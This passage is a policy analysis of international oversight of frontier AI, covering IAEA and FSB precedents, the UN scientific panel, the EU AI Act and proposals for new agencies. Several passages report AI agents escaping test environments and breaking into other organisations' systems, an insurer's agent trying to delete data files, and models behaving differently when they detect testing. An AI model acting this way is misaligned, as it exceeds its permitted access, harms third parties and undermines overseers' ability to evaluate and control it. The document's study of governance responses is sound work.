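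*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than inspect individual companies. Participating states would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether each state had adopted and was enforcing them. States could refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The scheme would exclude military AI, which makes it easier for states to accept.

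The scheme is attractive because it can start small. If a few large markets join, developers elsewhere have a reason to want their own government certified. Each government also keeps control over its own companies, which matters to states that would not admit foreign inspectors.

A ban is easier to enforce in aviation than it would be in AI, however, because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and the authorities there can see whose it is. A foreign model can write part of the software in a car or help design a medicine, and a customs officer inspecting the finished product cannot tell. A ban on "goods that embody AI" would therefore depend on declarations from manufacturers, which somebody would have to check. It might also be challenged under trade law, although trade agreements have exceptions for security. A narrower ban on selling access to the models themselves would be easier to enforce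 and would still cover much of the developers' income.

The threat of losing market access also doesn't work on a company that uses a model only for its own research, because it has no sales of that model to lose.

### Iran and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can refer a state to the UN Security Council, the only body that can order every country to impose sanctions. The IAEA's dealings with Iran are the longest-running test of this power of referral.

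The IAEA took a long time to refer Iran to the Security Council. Its Board formally found non-compliance in September 2005, three years after the exposure of Iran's secret programme, and voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to three with five abstentions. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. At least at first, the threat of referral produced more cooperation than the referral itself. During the talks, Iran suspended its enrichment of uranium and let inspectors use the wider access of the Additional Protocol. When the Board reported Iran to the Council, Iran resumed enrichment and ended that access.

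The sanctions became much heavier over the next few years, and in 2015 Iran accepted a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, to enrich it to at most 3.67%, and to allow extensive inspections. In return, the others agreed to lift sanctions. Many things besides the referral contributed to the deal, including American and European sanctions that went far beyond what the Council required. But the Council's resolutions gave those sanctions a legal basis that many countries respected.

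The United States left the deal in 2018. The Trump administration argued that it did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored the country's missiles and role in regional conflicts. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the limits, as the IAEA verified, but complied less and less as American sanctions intensified. Its stock of enriched uranium eventually grew, and before the attacks the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. The inspectors did their job throughout this period, but their reports that Iran was complying did not prevent the United States from reimposing sanctions, which presumably gave Iran less reason to keep complying.

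The resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal reversed the usual effect of the veto in the UN Security Council. Normally any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. Under this resolution, a participant in the deal could complain that Iran was in serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China called the move legally void and said they would not apply the sanctions.

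By then the Board had again found Iran in non-compliance, on 12 June 2025, and Israel had attacked the next day. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran cut back its cooperation with the IAEA. The attacks left the IAEA knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme, and a year later its inspectors were still waiting to find out what had happened to the uranium.

Some referrals don't get even this far. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was modelled on the IAEA and can send inspectors to any member state. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, Wasil and colleagues report, it lost some of its rights and privileges as a member. Such an organisation can do little more to a state by itself, and this was a minor penalty for a government fighting for survival. Russia repeatedly vetoed stronger action in the Security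 Council.

For frontier AI, referral to the UN Security Council looks nearly useless against the states that matter most, the United States and China, because both are permanent members and can veto its resolutions. They could agree in advance to a reversed veto like the one in the Iran deal, under which sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. But Iran accepted that clause under heavy sanctions, and nobody can put similar pressure on either the United States or China.

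### Do such bodies work?

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which collected 224 studies that tried to measure treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly failed to have their intended effects, but those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Among the features that drafters can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make the less successful kinds more effective.

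Trade and finance treaties may work better than others because the parties can answer a breach quickly and in kind. A country that raises a tariff in breach of an agreement can expect its partners to raise theirs, and its exporters will complain at home. Other governments lose little when a government mistreats its own citizens, so they usually do little about it. Frontier AI partly resembles trade, because developers sell abroad and care about foreign customers, but much of its risk concerns security, where treaties have a poor record.

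The review does not settle the question for monitoring bodies. Many of the treaties had no body to monitor them, and the FSB and the FATF are not based on treaties. Averaging across such different subjects can also hide successes. The finding on enforcement is only suggestive, because governments decide which treaties include enforcement and may reserve it for promises they already intend to keep.

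Research on the IMF faces the same difficulty. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries which accepted the IMF's rule against restricting payments for trade were much less likely to impose such restrictions later. Von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the IMF had encouraged countries to accept the rule only when they were ready to obey it, so most of the apparent effect came from which countries had joined. The same doubt applies to a voluntary AI agreement, because if only careful developers sign, the signatories will have a good safety record whether or not the agreement has any effect.

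Crises that did not happen are even harder to count. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year, and that a good monitoring body would cut this to 2%. The chance of fifteen years without a crisis is 54% if the body is useless and 74% if it is good. Someone who initially thought the body equally likely to be good or useless should, after fifteen years without a crisis, put the chance that it is good at only about 58%. A single crisis would be similarly weak evidence that the body is useless.

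The FSB's interim report credits the Basel reforms adopted so far with helping to prevent a worse crisis in 2023, when several American banks failed and the Swiss authorities had to arrange the rescue of Credit Suisse. This is plausible, since banks had much more capital than in 2007, but people with a stake in the reforms are judging what would have happened without them. A better indicator, which Quarles proposed in his foreword, is how often governments and central banks have to step in with extraordinary support. By that measure, the turmoil of March 2020 and the failures of 2023 both count against the system, even though neither became a full crisis.

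A body for frontier AI could collect better evidence of its own effectiveness. It could publish how many of its findings led to a change, how long each change took, and whether the fault was still there on retesting. It could also invite another group to hide a known fault in a test model and see whether its examiners found it. Together, these measures would show within a year or two whether the body could find problems and get them fixed, though not whether it had prevented a disaster.

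### Leverage over developers and their governments

Governments can order the frontier developers based in their countries to act on findings. Other governments have little direct leverage over the United States or China, and putting either on a grey list would not deter investors. The Netherlands and Taiwan control machines and factories that the American industry needs, but both depend on the United States for their security, so they seem very unlikely to cut off supplies over a failed safety test.

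A threat to cut off chip sales would have less force against China, because the United States and its allies already restrict sales of the most advanced chips to it. An offer to relax those restrictions in exchange for inspections might have more force, but American officials who see the restrictions as a way to stay ahead in AI would resist it.

Foreign governments have more influence over the companies. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the second 737 MAX to crash in five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Until then most regulators had largely trusted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. They could stop doing so without US permission, and once enough of them had, the FAA's position became very hard to maintain. The visible wreckage strengthened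 their case. A finding that an AI model might help someone build a weapon would be easier to dispute.

The strength of this kind of pressure depends more on which countries act together, and how many, than on the wording of the threat. If a developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in countries that would suspend sales after a serious finding, a three-month suspension would cost it $2.5 billion, and it would gladly spend a few hundred million to avoid that. If those countries provide only 2% of its income, the suspension would cost $200 million, and the developer might prefer to wait or to withdraw its product.

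Governments can avoid negotiating a response to each finding by agreeing in advance what it will trigger, as they have done in banking. Every year since 2011, the FSB has published a list of the 29 or 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. National rules then require those banks to hold extra capital and other funds that can absorb losses. Members of an AI body could similarly write into their laws what happens when the body reports that a model has failed an agreed test. For example, the developer might have 30 days to reply, after which the national regulator would have another 30 to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so.

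A regulator in Washington or Beijing could still decide to do nothing, but a named official would have to sign the decision, and a legislature or court could ask about it later. This pressure is modest, and probably about as much as either government would accept at the start.

Banks, hospitals and government departments buy a great deal of AI, and their contracts could also require suppliers to respond to the monitoring body's findings. Insurers could require the same before they cover losses that a model causes. Both buyers and insurers would need findings about particular models.

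None of this works well on open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, so a finding has to come before release to be of much use. For unreleased models, governments could make permission to sell a developer's released models depend on its answers about the ones it uses internally. A company that sells nothing abroad could ignore that condition, but frontier training is so expensive that few developers can afford to give up their foreign customers.

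## What existing bodies do about frontier AI

Several international bodies already work on frontier AI, but only one of them, the European Commission, can legally require a developer to answer its questions. The others rely on published research, information from their members, or what companies choose to report. A new body that repeated their work would compete with them for the same few experts.

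### The Financial Stability Board's warning

Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026, shortly before their meeting in North Carolina. He told them that frontier AI's most immediate threat to the financial system was its effect on cyberattacks.

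Bailey also warned that many countries lack safeguards on how developers build, release and deploy advanced models, and he wanted governments everywhere to treat this as a priority (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised his request as "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment".

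Bailey wrote shortly after advanced models had acted without permission against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. Such attacks could affect many banks at once because they depend on the same few cloud and software suppliers. Bailey therefore asked financial firms to prepare for several firms failing at the same time, and to be able to restore their systems from "bare metal", meaning onto wiped machines. Martin points out that Britain's register of national risks includes an attack that overwrites financial data. Recovery could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their balances might all try to withdraw their money.

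That is a worst case. When Bailey wrote, software companies were issuing more security fixes than before, but nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws on a large scale.

His advice to banks was much more specific than his advice about developers. Banks can test whether they can rebuild their systems from nothing, but governments advised to support safe model release still have to work out what that involves, and the FSB has no test results from developers to help them.

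Bailey wrote again on 12 October, before the ministers' next meeting. He again named AI as a risk, along with volatile government bond markets and private credit (lending by funds instead of banks). In its announcement of the letter, which Basar reproduces, the FSB promised more work next year on the safe adoption of AI "across the financial system". This is a narrower subject than the release of frontier models, and one the FSB's members can act on.

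### Twelve practices for financial firms

The FSB's main product on AI is a list of 12 "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them all. The first four cover how a firm governs its use of AI, including who is accountable and what records it keeps. Practices 5 to 10 cover particular uses of AI, from assessing the risk beforehand to keeping humans in charge afterwards. The last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers. All 12 are voluntary, and the FSB expects more of a large bank that uses AI in critical work than of a small firm that uses it to summarise documents.

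After the consultation, the FSB changed its advice on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This warning seems right, because a clerk told to reduce the number of failed payments would know not to delete the records of them, but an agent might not. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

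When the Financial Stability Board (2026) released the draft in June, it said the practices were not designed to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond. Most of the twelve practices concern AI that a firm has chosen to use. A bank could follow all of those practices and still lose its data to a criminal using a model the bank never bought. The cyber security practice would help the bank defend itself, but none of the twelve helps anyone decide whether the developer should have released the model.

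### Why a finance mandate stops short of developers

The FSB's Charter lets it assess any weakness in the global financial system, which clearly covers AI models that help criminals attack banks. But its member financial authorities have no power over companies like OpenAI that train these models. Bank supervisors can only tell banks to act, for example by strengthening their defences or no longer using a particular model. The European Central Bank told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threats from new AI models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

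EU financial supervisors can oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on, under a law on the digital resilience of finance. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If enough banks came to depend on one AI developer, the supervisors could presumably add it to the list. But they would then examine whether its service to banks was secure and reliable, not what a criminal could do with its next model.

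PYMNTS interprets Bailey's August letter as a call for financial regulators to shift responsibility for safety controls back to the developers. In the FSB's own summary, he addresses "jurisdictions", which is more realistic. A finance minister can raise the matter in cabinet, but another ministry probably regulates AI developers, if any does.

The FSB says it is looking at what it can do "within its mandate and expertise", and it is probably wise to stay within them. Its few dozen staff know about banks. To examine frontier models, it would need different staff and members, so it would in effect become another organisation.

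The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could still contribute evidence about AI-enabled attacks. Banks will be among the first to suffer if criminals use frontier models well, and their supervisors can make them report attacks. In April 2025 the FSB finished a common format for financial firms' reports of operational incidents, including cyberattacks. If supervisors added a question about whether AI seemed to be involved, the FSB could tell other bodies how often firms report this and in which countries. The answers would be imperfect because victims often cannot tell what tools an attacker used.

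### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also issue shorter briefs on subjects it chooses and update the Assembly up to twice a year. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

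More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 places. The Secretary-General proposed a list with no more than two people of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and two countries abstaining. The American delegate argued that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The panel has no power to do that, so the United States was presumably objecting to what its findings might lead to.

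Two Americans and two Chinese nationals nonetheless sit on the panel, because its members serve in a personal capacity and do not need their governments' support. In March they elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presented the panel's first findings on 1 July, four months after it first met. The panel could work much faster than the IPCC partly because governments do not approve its text. Its first full report is due in 2027.

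The panel's most useful finding for anyone designing a monitoring body is that governments largely depend on AI companies for evidence about safety. Companies design most of the safety tests they apply to their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Even honest results can mislead, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The panel also reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from private companies. It therefore has good reason to think that withheld evidence is a large part of the problem.

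The panel may study existing research and consult outside experts, but it cannot require a developer to give it anything. In a United Nations (2026) press release, the UN's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the panel's report as "independently verified". That description is too strong, because the members reviewed published work, including figures from developers, and a review of published test scores cannot show whether a company ran the tests properly.

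The panel also draws on some of the same work as other bodies. Its source for the sentence about goodwill is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs. This is not improper, since few people know the subject as well as he does. But a minister who reads the same finding in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations.

Resolution 79/325 also excludes military AI. The panel leaves out autonomous weapons and treats malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate. This exclusion probably helped the resolution pass, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which might help terrorists and armies in the same way.

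### Is the panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not explained how it protects its independence from companies or governments. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism comes from people who wanted such a panel.

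Governments cannot filter the UN panel's findings the way delegates can when they approve an IPCC summary line by line. According to the UN's FAQ, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel's members state in their preliminary report that they had full discretion over what went into it. Governments still have some influence over the agenda, because they set the panel's deadlines and the panel has said it is ready to take on tasks they give it.

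The criticism of the panel's funding is harder to answer. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The preliminary report names them but gives no amounts or conditions. Members have to declare their interests to the UN, but the report includes none of these declarations. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want the panel to publish the declarations, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest and take its funding from a common pool, so that nobody can link a particular government's money to a particular finding.

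They also object to how the panel handles disagreement. The panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree, but its report presents a broad consensus and adds only that no member necessarily endorses every point. A government deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk of losing control of AI would learn more from a note that, say, 28 members thought the risk was serious and 12 did not, with the reasons for each view.

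The panel criticises companies for assessing themselves but relies on figures from those companies or groups close to them. It had few alternatives because outsiders have so little access. It could at least say who produced each figure and whether anyone else had reproduced it.

Tucker and colleagues argue less convincingly that the panel gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to harms from existing systems. The report also covers jobs, education, child safety, human rights and languages that AI handles poorly. But they are right that the panel should explain how it ranked its subjects, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the interests of the panel's best-known members.

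The secretariat is another weakness because the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates it, has its own policies to promote. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues propose a clear firewall between the two, which would make that claim easier to believe and would probably not cost much.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member, in which companies, researchers and civil society groups can also take part. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel was to present its preliminary report there, which governments had had less than a week to read.

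The Dialogue was not designed to produce commitments. It cannot regulate or enforce, and under the resolution two co-chairs summarise the discussion instead of governments negotiating an agreement. The co-chairs are also to look for common ground among governments before 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York and the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel. The results of the Geneva meeting therefore serve mainly as material for that review.

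The Dialogue is still useful to governments that aren't invited to other meetings on AI. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. At the Dialogue, they can hear the same scientific findings as everyone else at the same time and say which risks worry them. They can question a developer there only if it chooses to come, and it doesn't have to answer.

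### The Safety Report and the testing institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and narrower than the UN panel. Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 agreed to commission it, and Bengio has chaired it since. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to say. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

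The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. Its writers also published short updates between the first two editions, because a yearly report was too slow. *Time* magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition, though it had backed the first. This had little effect on the content, since the report depends on published research and on experts who can write without a government's permission. But the country with the most frontier developers now supports neither of the two scientific assessments.

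The most relevant group for testing models is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten governments and institutes, including the EU's AI Office, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States, first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and adopted the current name in December 2025. The change fits a wider move away from the word "safety". Britain's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

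Members of the network have run joint tests. In 2025, several institutes gave AI agents the same tasks in different languages to see, for example, whether the agents would leak private data or help with fraud. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently, not to judge particular models. If the same test gives different results in Tokyo and London because the teams set up the agent differently, neither result is much use to a third government.

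The British and American institutes have also had agreements with leading developers that let them see models before public release. These agreements are voluntary and made with individual institutes, so the network as a whole has no right to what an institute finds. An institute that learned something alarming from a company in confidence might be unable to tell the other members. The network also has no power over developers. Its members can warn a company or their own government, which then decides whether to act.

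### What companies report to the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, collects reports from developers of advanced AI on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. In February 2025 it launched a common questionnaire for these reports, which includes questions on how developers identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents. It published the first 20 sets of answers that April, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

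Participating companies all answer the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare than their own safety documents. A reader can compare how two developers say they decide whether a model is ready for release, and can see when one of them avoids the question. But the OECD does not check the answers, participation is voluntary, and the questions are more about procedures than particular models. A company could describe a very good procedure for reporting incidents without disclosing that it had a recent incident.

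The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which it compiles largely from news reports. The monitor is useful for harms that happen in public, like a fraud with a cloned voice, but it will miss anything a developer has kept to itself. To find those cases, the OECD would need its members to pass laws requiring companies to report incidents.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the powers that the other bodies lack. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also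 order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026). A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The 15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million.

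These powers also cover American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU. They work much like the threat of losing market access in aviation, except that the Commission deals directly with the company, without first assessing whether its home government is competent.

The first serious test of these powers may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026).

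Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission has two possible answers. The weaker one is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to collect data. The better answer may be that developers must address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. But that duty belongs to the provider of a model covered by the Act, so the Commission may still have to show that the model, or a closely related one, was on the EU market.

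The result matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption applies, the one international authority with real power over developers cannot act until a model is nearly ready for sale, and some of the most worrying incidents happen before then. The same gap affects models that a company uses only for its own research.

The Commission is also a poor substitute for a global body. It answers to 27 countries, and its job is to protect people in the EU. It must keep companies' secrets, so it can't freely pass what it learns to Brazil or the UN panel, although the AI Act lets it share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A developer that finds the rules too strict can keep a model out of the EU, and the Commission then has little power over it.

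### The work that nobody does

National governments can act more forcefully than any of these bodies. In June 2026 a directive from the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise the directive as executive discretion that followed no statutory process. Customers in other countries also lost the models, and no international body had the evidence to tell their governments whether the US had a good reason.

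The most obvious gap is that nobody has the task of combining the evidence that different authorities hold about a model. The British institute may hold test results on a model while the Commission holds an incident report on it and the US government has intelligence about who is misusing it. Tietmeyer found the same gap in finance in 1999, and a forum with a small secretariat was enough to start closing it. AI regulators would first need agreements on secrecy and, in most countries outside the EU, laws that let them collect the evidence.

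Nobody examines governments either. Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions lack safeguards for frontier models, but no body publishes a table showing which ones, as the FSB does for banking reforms. Compulsory peer review could produce such a table fairly cheaply. Developers would not have to reveal any secrets, because the laws are public and officials can say whether they have ever used them.

Neither the UN panel nor the AI Act covers military AI. Governments would probably refuse to let an international body into military laboratories, so excluding military AI may be necessary to reach any agreement on other AI.

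In the table, "no" means that the body has neither the task nor the legal power, even if some of its members do related work.

| Job | FSB | UN panel | Safety Report | Institutes' network | OECD | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review research on AI risks | For finance | Yes | Yes | On test methods | Yes | For its own use |
| Test frontier models | No | No | No | Members do, mostly by agreement | No | Yes, if it chooses |
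| Demand evidence from developers | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Receive compulsory incident reports from developers | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Restrict a model | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Combine confidential evidence from regulators worldwide | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Review how each government oversees its developers | No | No | No | No | No | No |
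| Examine models that companies use only internally | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Monitor military AI | No | No | No | No | No | No |

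## Proposals for a new frontier AI body, tested on one case

Several proposed international bodies would fill some of these gaps. Only one proposal has become a signed treaty, and the organisation it creates has no stated role in testing models or questioning developers. Most of the proposals are for a coordinating board, an inspectorate, a scientific panel, or an agency that does several jobs.

### A board modelled on the FSB

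Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They took the FSB as their model. With support from national regulators and international standard-setting bodies, the board would pool expertise to prevent AI-related crises and to stop any that occurred from spreading. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, because Bremmer and Suleyman thought these companies matter to political stability much as the largest banks matter to financial stability. (The same essay called for a scientific body like the IPCC and for an arrangement between the United States and China to limit dangerous competition.)

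The proposal describes the board's purpose more fully than its powers. Few of the board's members could demand evidence from a developer as bank supervisors can from a bank, and direct contact with companies would help only while they were willing to talk. The board could, however, name the developers whose failures could do the most damage, as the FSB does with the world's most important banks. Its members could then impose legal duties on the listed developers, such as reporting a serious incident within three days.

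### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

Belfield proposes one of the more detailed versions of an "IAEA for AI". This International AI Agency would set standards for developing frontier AI safely, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to the technology. The last task, borrowed from the IAEA's Statute, would give poorer countries a reason to join, but the agency would probably also face the same disputes as the IAEA over how much to spend on each task.

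Inspections would come last. The network of AI safety institutes would first test new models and agree on how to test them, and governments would work towards common standards at the international AI summits. Staff could then check whether companies had published what they promised, which requires no access. Next they could try monitoring data centres remotely. In one method, an auditor sends coded questions to chips picked at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation itself. Auditors would visit data centres only after these steps, to make sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

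The International AI Agency would monitor companies and their facilities. Belfield contrasts this with the plan by Trager, Harack and colleagues to certify each country's regulation, though the difference is one of degree.

The plan assumes that frontier training keeps getting bigger. By Belfield's figures, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations (10,000 times as many as GPT-4), tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with far less computing, or to spread one run over many small sites.

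Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replies that the main governments accept that frontier AI could seriously threaten national security, and that testing models will show how large the threat is. This reply works for existing models but less well for future ones, which nobody can test yet. But the critics probably exaggerate the consensus of the 1950s, when "nonproliferation" was not yet a policy term.

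Another objection is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot see or weigh. Belfield answers that although the finished model may be intangible, making it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. This is a good answer for catching an undeclared training run, but it does not help much once training is over, because someone can copy a finished model, or use it to discover something dangerous, and leave little for an inspector to find.

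The IAEA's record is more mixed than its critics or its defenders suggest. Its inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme but caught North Korea's false declaration. Some critics argue that the agency has failed and should not be copied, but Belfield says that most assessments are favourable and credit it with building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. An AI inspectorate with a similar record would be useful, provided that governments had other sources of warning.

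Hatz lists further differences: AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology; private companies do much of the AI research; and AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz still defends the comparison, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, and because old proposals make ambitious new ones easier to discuss. These are better reasons to study nuclear history than to build an IAEA for AI.

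### A scientific panel

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in 2023, before the UN panel existed. The Commission, which would have no power over anyone, would bring together experts from many countries to assess AI's opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Because there was little research to assess, it might also hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a common framework for combining scattered studies.

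Ho and colleagues wanted the scientists clearly separated from the governments. Even so, they doubted that a panel with broad political representation could reach scientific agreement on AI, and thought smaller, less formal panels might respond faster. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* now do most of what they had in mind. A third panel would add little unless it had access to unpublished evidence.

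### Agencies that do several jobs

Ho and colleagues gave many of the remaining jobs to an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, to inspections of large data centres. To persuade states to join, the organisation could offer them access to advanced models or computing power.

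Those models might come from another institution they proposed, a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which governments and companies would together develop or buy advanced AI for countries that lack it. The Collaborative could also use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, but it would risk spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Their AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, as CERN does in particle physics, though it might take safety researchers away from the companies that train the models.

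*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), by two academics who were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, proposes an agency that would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could begin the work with scientific institutions, civil society groups and willing companies, so that the United States and China could not delay it.

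This is probably the quickest way to start an agency with real staff. But apart from Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, these countries have authority over few frontier developers. The agency would learn mainly what American and Chinese companies had already decided to release.

In May 2026, OpenAI supported a US-led AI body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI.

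OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum in early July. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him describing it as "a governance mechanism over the labs". The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules.

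SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question because outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Altman's incentive would give forum members access to models owned by the companies the forum is supposed to govern, so disciplining a leading company could mean losing some of that access.

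Chesterman and Hall object that Altman's plan does not mention the UN. American leadership may be a bigger obstacle for China. Hatz cites the precedent of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946. The plan would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One study in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

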